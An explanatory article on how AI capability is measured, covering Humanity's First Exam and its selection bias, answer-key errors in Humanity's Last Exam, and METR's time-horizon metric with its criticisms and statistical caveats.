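*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models solve easy problems, whereas most benchmarks measure how difficult a problem a model can solve. The exam has 544 questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*,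 the questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

The researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly. In every family, each of the five got at least one right answer in four. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. For the least reliable of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

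Much of the drop follows from asking for several right answers at once. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, four answers will all be right

0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time. The five best models did only slightly worse than that. The strict score therefore doesn't reveal a new weakness, but it shows how much a small error rate matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

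Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. That is what we would expect if the model loses detail when it first converts the picture, because later reasoning can't recover it. The 73% depends partly on how many of the exam's questions use pictures, so it isn't an estimate of how often vision causes errors in ordinary use.

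### Choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve and surprising for a model to fail. These rules suit an exam meant to find weak points, but they make its questions unlike a random sample of easy questions.

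The effect can be large. Suppose models get 9,000 easy questions right 99.9% of the time and another 1,000 right 90% of the time. Five models try each question four times, for 20 tries per question. If the tries are independent, at least one model will make an error on about 2% of the first group and 88% of the second, and those questions will pass the filter.

| | All 10,000 questions | The roughly 1,060 that pass |
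|---|---|---|
| Share that are the riskier kind | 10% | 83% |
| Right on one try | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| Right four times out of four | 96.2% | 71.3% |

The filter multiplies the error rate by nearly eight without any change in the models. It also widens the gap between being right once and being right every time, because a question that a model gets wrong once in four tries is one it answers inconsistently. The figures for easy questions in general are probably better than the exam's, but we would need a random sample to know by how much.

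The filter also puts the five models it used at a disadvantage. For example, a question may have passed the filter because of a mistake that only GPT-5.5 made, which would lower that model's score more than a rival's. GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of the five, so some of its lead over them could come from how the questions were selected.

The failures are still real. Most people can answer these questions, and models that help to prove theorems still get some of them wrong. The exam is good evidence that models have gaps in ability, but it doesn't reliably show what share of tasks those gaps affect.

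*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, has a similar bias at the other end of the scale. Its makers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This is partly why scores were very low when the exam came out in 2025. Both exams left out questions on which models did well, so comparing a model's scores on the two can't show whether it is better at hard questions than at easy ones.

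Filtering can also keep questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The official answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible, so a physicist who answered every question correctly would have scored about 84%. The reviewers had picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the error rate may be lower among other questions.

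### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tries to avoid abstract units by measuring tasks in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster than people.

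METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and combines the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is how long the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that METR measures a task's difficulty with a stopwatch and Epoch infers it from models' scores.

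GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes a few months later. METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months.

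Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but Lewis argues that they don't measure capability on a natural scale either. Opus 4.6's horizon is 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's. If each minute counted equally, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

### A few long tasks

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that it depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a forum post, points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original data included only 14 tasks of that length. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks came from cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas where AI companies were working hard to improve their models. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even without meaning to.

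The post gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR estimated at 59 minutes even though it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, but the model failed all of them, which lowered the whole curve.

METR has since expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but the models have improved too. By January 2026 the collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

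Succeeding at more tasks can also lower a model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the shortest tasks, and Lewis found that changing those failures to successes would lower its time horizon by about 25%. The failures flatten the fitted curve, so without them it would be steeper and fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's staff have answered some of the criticism. One of them, commenting on the forum post in a personal capacity, tried a different curve and still got exponential growth. The growth is exponential because task lengths are spread out so that each doubling in length contains a similar number of tasks, and models solve more of them at a fairly steady rate. Lewis calculates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6 percentage points in the score on the whole collection. The long-term trend is therefore based on far more than 14 tasks, unlike the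 position of any one recent model.

### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. METR found a mixture of the two for GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and was inconsistent on the rest.

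*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated attempts at tasks by 26 models. If only a task's length mattered and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Tasks that take people equally long can be reliably easy or reliably impossible for the same model. The time horizon reduces this variation to a single boundary, which makes the model look much less jagged than it is.

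This also determines how much a model gains from repeated attempts. The table compares two imaginary models, one with an even chance on every task and one that resembles GPT-5.

| Pattern of success | One attempt | At least one success in six | Six successes in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at an even chance | 50% | 66% | 34% |

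Suppose two models have the same average score, but only one of them is consistent, meaning that it gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. A tester who allows one attempt per task can't tell them apart. Accepting any success in six attempts would make the consistent model score much lower than the other, while requiring six out of six would make it score much higher. In mathematics, a single success is enough if a program can check the proof, but one correct invoice among five wrong ones is no use to someone who has a model send them out.

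Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's time scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for models as those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But METR fits its curve by assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and this smooths over a range where human time barely predicts how hard a task is for a model.

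### Tools and tasks without an answer key

METR gives the models tools, such as the ability to run code, and generally lets people use the same ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* allows no outside tools, so that it tests the model alone. Tools help with some tasks far more than others. Suppose two tasks each take ten steps and a model gets every step right 90% of the time, so it completes either task in about 35% of attempts. If eight steps of one task are arithmetic, a calculator makes those steps certain and raises the success rate to 0.9² = 81%. If the other task consists of judging photographs, the calculator doesn't help and the rate stays at 35%. The calculator makes the model more useful, but it also makes its success rates more uneven across tasks.

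METR's original tasks all had answers that a program could check. This favours the models, because they have been trained so heavily on checkable work. METR reports that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It also expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across different kinds of paid work, so a model with a horizon of a week in software might have one of an hour or less elsewhere.

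The November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Such weaknesses would count for little in a collection of mainly software tasks, however long its longest task took.
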